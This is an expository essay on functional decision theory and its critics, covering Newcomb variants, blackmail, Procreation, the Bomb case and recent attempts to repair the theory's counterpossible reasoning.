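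In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the agent can keep the rest of the world fixed. When he imagines the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, its laws of nature are so different that it has no atoms.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. They point out that mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may be true. An agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change. The comparison with mathematicians works while the agent is still deciding, because it doesn't yet know what its procedure will return. It works less well once Fiona is nearly certain that she will take one box but still has to work out what would happen if she took both.

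They also argue that CDT has the same problem. In a deterministic world an agent can perform only one act, yet a causal agent compares several. Schwarz replies that a causal agent who considers taking one box imagines a world in which its decision function returns "one box", and he sees nothing impossible in that. FDT's problem is similar but harder, because determinism rules out the other acts only given the actual past and laws, whereas arithmetic rules out a different output in every possible world.

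Schwarz wonders why a functional agent can't suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem. Such agents could exist, so it would not be supposing something impossible. This supposition would suit Newcomb's problem, where the predictor studied the agent. Whether it would suit the prisoner's dilemma between twins is less clear, since the agent did nothing to shape its twin.

An essay published online in June 2026 considers another repair, in which the agent asks how well it would expect to do if it learned that its procedure returns A. This also avoids impossible suppositions, but the essay points out that it turns FDT into updateless EDT. If a gene makes people both ill and likely to smoke, learning that its procedure returns "smoke" is evidence that the agent has the gene, so the agent abstains. FDT therefore needs a way to tell real dependence from correlation, even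 if it doesn't need counterpossibles.

### Two full boxes

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent. The predictor, who is right 99 per cent of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in the first box after seeing the million. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

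CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, for $1,001,000. Fiona takes only the million. She doesn't revise her probabilities when she sees the money. What she sees determines which of her procedure's inputs she considers, in this case "full". Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the second were empty. The two possible outputs for "full" are then worth

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q

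both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q

and taking one box is better for any q. In fact q is 1, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing a full box, so Fiona has no reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty one. With 1,000 agents of each kind, the results are as follows.

| | Would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million | Would take both |
|---|---|---|
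| See a full box | 990 agents, $1,000,000 each | 10 agents, $1,001,000 each |
| See an empty box | 10 agents, $1,000 each | 990 agents, $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

Everyone can see the contents, so grouping agents by their evidence is the same here as grouping them by what is in the boxes. Functional agents don't do better in either group. They do better only on average across both groups, and that average includes boxes the agent can see it doesn't have.

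Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the choice is equivalent to one in Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver will take the agent to the city only in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce a promise to pay, but she detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. If dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an agent who would pay expects to lose $10,990, and one who wouldn't expects to lose $990,000. Causal and evidential agents would both keep their money once in the city, so the driver usually leaves them to die. Many people think a rational agent would pay even though the ride is already over. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the transparent boxes differently only because of how the stories are told. They grant that the hitchhiker's case has moral overtones, and a causal theorist can say that these explain why paying seems right.

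A theorist could keep FDT's account of what depends on the agent's decision procedure but hold fixed whatever the agent has already seen. An agent following this theory would still take one box when the box is opaque and refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail and Torture. It would take both boxes when they are transparent. But the driver would leave it in the desert, and it would count its evidence twice in cases like the calculator bet.

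### A dollar for the blackmailer

Schwarz thinks a case of blackmail shows most clearly what is wrong with ignoring what one has seen. An agent will be ruined if its indiscretion becomes public, and it can keep the secret by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the agent is certain that it will never face a similar choice. FDT recommends refusing, because agents who refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane, because the agent has already received the demand and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

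Yudkowsky and Soares give figures for a similar case, in which the demand is $1,000 and publication would cost $1,000,000. Let e be the probability that the blackmailer mistakenly targets someone who would refuse. An agent who would pay always receives the demand, so

V(pay) = −1,000

V(refuse) = −1,000,000e.

If e is 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, so Fiona refuses. She refuses even after receiving the letter, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her the full $1,000,000. If e is above 0.001, she pays.

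By the same calculation, FDT gives the advice Schwarz objects to in his example only when the blackmailer almost never targets people who would refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a functional agent refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a million. If the rate is one in 100,000, refusing costs $10 on average, so the agent pays.

The LessWrong user dxu, defending functional decision theory, replied that Schwarz had assumed the person receiving the demand was real. According to dxu, someone who refuses is probably a hypothetical version of the agent that the blackmailer considered and decided not to target. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. dxu's reply also doesn't cover a real agent whom a fallible blackmailer has targeted by mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this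 agent should refuse and take the loss.

In another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, the agent is deciding whether to have a child, which would make his life miserable. He thinks his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT had recommended not having a child, the agent might never have existed. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0. Let s be the probability that his father followed FDT, and suppose his father would have had a child if he didn't follow it. Then the output "have a child" is worth 10 and the output "have no child" is worth 100 × (1 − s), so a functional agent has a child if s is above 0.9. A causal agent with the same father takes his existence for granted, has no child, and gets a life worth 100.

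One commenter objected that the story requires an endless line of fathers who all reasoned this way, since the first would have had no reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz replied that he meant a case where the father's choice is only likely to match the son's, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which functional agents do better there.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem, roughly one where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. They can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of Fiona. Fiona always loses, while other agents might not, even though the punishment depends only on what people do. Schwarz adds that a causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box.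 Without a definition that both sides accept, we can't use the claim to settle whether Procreation counts against FDT.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, which will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she had simulated the agent and predicted that it would take the right-hand box. If she had predicted the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. She left a note explaining this, and she makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

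A functional agent takes the left-hand box. Let D be the number of dollars whose loss would be as bad as burning to death. Because the predictor errs only once in 10²⁴ cases, the output "left" costs D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars on average, while the output "right" costs $100. "Left" therefore costs less unless D is more than 100 trillion trillion. If the predictor erred once in a million cases, an agent that valued its life at more than $100 million would take the right-hand box.

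MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent that is certain which state it is in and what each act will bring should choose the act with the highest utility. He thinks any theory should satisfy this, because an agent that is certain of everything relevant doesn't need expected utility. He says that a similar principle for near-certainty would also rule out FDT, in case someone objects that nobody should be completely certain of anything they see.

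Functional theorists had already rejected a related principle. In Death on Olympus, Levinstein and Soares argued that an act can be best even if every alternative causally dominates it, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that every decision theory has its own notion of dominance. But the agent on Olympus chooses without knowing where Death is, while the agent in Bomb can see the bomb. Someone could therefore agree with Levinstein and Soares about Olympus and still take the right-hand box.

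One commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the verdict also depends on what the predictor showed the simulated agent. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, the forecast depends only on what the agent does when she sees none. A functional agent can then plan to take the left-hand box if it is empty and the right-hand box if the left-hand box contains a bomb. FDT recommends taking the left-hand box and burning only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

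Abram Demski defended the recommendation by appealing to updateless decision theory, which he considers a more concrete version of the same idea. Taking the left-hand box is part of the best policy to choose in advance, because an agent with that policy will almost certainly never see the bomb. He thinks a decision problem should specify clearly how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how they do across that whole process. MacAskill can answer that Bomb does specify this, and that it doesn't help the agent who is now looking at the bomb.

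MacAskill also objects that judging by earlier probabilities would make people ignore what they learn. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. By their earlier probabilities, he says, they should choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy from the start is to choose whichever one turns out to taste better. A policy can respond to evidence, and it usually recommends what an agent who updated would do. Following the best policy differs from updating in cases like Bomb, where what the agent sees depends on how it would respond.

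Functional agents almost never burn in Bomb, because predictors almost never make the mistake that the story requires. The June 2026 essay describes a case in which the harm is common. Everyone in the world falls asleep, and a predictor who is 99.9 per cent accurate wakes only the people he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. Cutting off the leg does no good by then, but FDT recommends it if waking is valuable enough. Almost every functional agent who wakes therefore loses a leg. This case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of $1,000. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because agents who pay tend to survive must either accept the amputation or find a difference between the two cases.

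### The same procedure or a telltale sign

Critics also doubt that FDT recommends taking one box as often as its defenders suggest. MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't model the agent's reasoning. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she could just check the agent's nationality. Nationality doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision procedure, so an agent following FDT would take both boxes. Demski suggested accepting this result. MacAskill thinks FDT then loses much of its appeal, since people who favour taking one box don't seem to care how the predictor makes her forecast.

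This example is weaker than it looks. An agent who knows that it is Scottish and that the predictor checks only nationality learns nothing more about the box from its choice. EDT therefore also recommends taking both boxes, as it does for people who know their own eye colour in Wells's case. MacAskill's objection is stronger if the agent doesn't know which sign the predictor used. EDT may then recommend taking one box, while FDT recommends taking both if the sign is something like nationality.

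Predictors can also fall between these extremes. Suppose a physical condition makes people likely to take one box and also causes money to appear in the box. FDT treats this as only a correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that a person checks for the condition and puts the money in. At first the person does this without knowing why, but in each later case they understand more about how the agent thinks. At some point FDT must switch to recommending one box, and MacAskill finds it implausible that a tiny physical change could make such a difference.

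MacAskill also denies that there is any fact about which procedure a physical object runs. A foreign calculator might work like ours, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means here, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer, but if people there read it the opposite way, the two calculators compute the same thing. He concludes that whether a predictor ran the agent's procedure depends on how we interpret the predictor's symbols. On a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might run it too, and the agent would have to count economic changes among the results of its choice.

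Some of the benefits that Yudkowsky and Soares claim for FDT depend on the answer to Schwarz's question about how far the supposition reaches. In one of their examples, each of ten people can spend $1,000 to vote and receives $1,000,000 if all ten do. Causal agents who know that the others are causal agents stay at home, unless they already expect everyone else to vote. Functional agents vote because they expect the others to reason the same way. But ten real people would have different memories and beliefs, so even if they all used FDT, they would give it different inputs. FDT then has to say whether a different output for one input would mean a different output for another.

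### A good choice or a good disposition

MacAskill and Schwarz accept that being the kind of agent who refuses blackmail can be beneficial, but they deny that this makes refusing the right choice once the demand has arrived. MacAskill draws a comparison with chess, where players win by checkmate but do better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. A theory of right action can likewise be the standard for judging choices without being the method people use to make them.

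He argues that Yudkowsky and Soares don't make clear whether FDT is a standard for right acts or a procedure for living well. Sometimes they compare how much agents get out of life, and sometimes how well agents would do on average if they faced the same problem repeatedly. If FDT is a procedure for living well, it isn't a rival to CDT, which is a standard for right acts. The best procedure also depends on the world. For example, almost any other theory would be better in a world where people burn functional decision theorists at the stake.

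MacAskill prefers a "global" version of CDT, which judges both acts and dispositions by their effects. Defecting can then be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if the best disposition is to cooperate. A cooperative disposition could be best if such dilemmas recur, or if other people can tell what someone is like. He accepts that the best disposition will sometimes produce an irrational act.

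Yudkowsky and Soares reject this separation. They think that if it is rational to bind oneself in advance to leave the $1,000, it must also be rational to leave it without having done so, especially since binding oneself takes foresight and may cost money. They also doubt that the right theory could advise agents to stop using it, as CDT advises agents to stop using CDT before a predictor makes her forecast. Joyce and some other causal theorists accept this change of advice as rational.

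Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants instead. In his prisoner's dilemma, twins who both stay silent get one year each, and twins who both confess get five. If only one confesses, that twin goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose each twin cares equally about both sentences. If the other twin stays silent, staying silent means two years in total and confessing means ten. If the other confesses, the total is ten either way. Staying silent is never worse and sometimes better, so a causal agent with these preferences has good reason to do it. A proud agent, likewise, might rather be ruined than give in to blackmail. Schwarz would build causal agents like these for a world like ours. They would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

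### Predictors as opponents in a game

In August 2025, a defender of FDT on LessWrong blamed critiques of the theory on confusion about problems like Newcomb's. The June 2026 essay replied in effect that FDT has no real content, because it depends on an unexplained notion of how one algorithm's output would affect another's. The essay originally counted Levinstein among academic decision theorists who accept FDT, but after a correction it counted none.

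A response in July 2026 conceded that FDT's definitions were inadequate and proposed a "pragmatic" version that does without them. The agent works out what CDT recommends, then looks for processes in the world that match its own decision-making once it has translated their inputs and outputs. It acts on a probable match if doing so has a higher expected utility than CDT's choice.

Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent believes that the predictor's reasoning matches its own with probability m, and that otherwise the opaque box is empty. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000m, and taking both is worth $1,000, so the agent takes one box if m is above 0.001.

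On this version the two calculators match, because anyone can translate between them by changing the signs. A person's brain and the US economy might match under some translation, but nobody has found one that the person could use. The sudden switch that worries MacAskill happens when the agent finds a match it can use. According to the response, there would also be a second switch, because an agent clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality.

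This response replaces a question about impossible worlds with one about what an agent can find out. A drawback is that two agents facing the same predictor may rightly choose differently because one is better at finding matches. The response also concedes that the method would fail against a predictor who rewarded the agent for choosing its second-best option.

The response also treats a predictor who responds to what an agent would have done as another player in a game. It compares Bomb to an attack by an extortionist who encrypts a company's data only if he expects the company to pay $100 for its return. Attacking a company that refuses wastes his effort and may bring in the police, so a policy of refusing usually keeps him away. Very rarely, he misjudges such a company and attacks it, and it loses its data. The response accepts that loss as a consequence of following a good policy. It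 doesn't claim that this makes refusing rational, since game theorists have long disagreed about whether a player should carry out a commitment that no longer benefits them.

The comparison makes taking the left-hand box seem more reasonable partly because it gives the predictor a motive. Companies that refuse to pay deter an extortionist who is still choosing his victims. In Bomb, the predictor is dead and no one else is left, so taking the left-hand box deters nobody. Functional decision theory still requires the agent to burn to death by following a policy that has already failed in the only case the agent will ever face.
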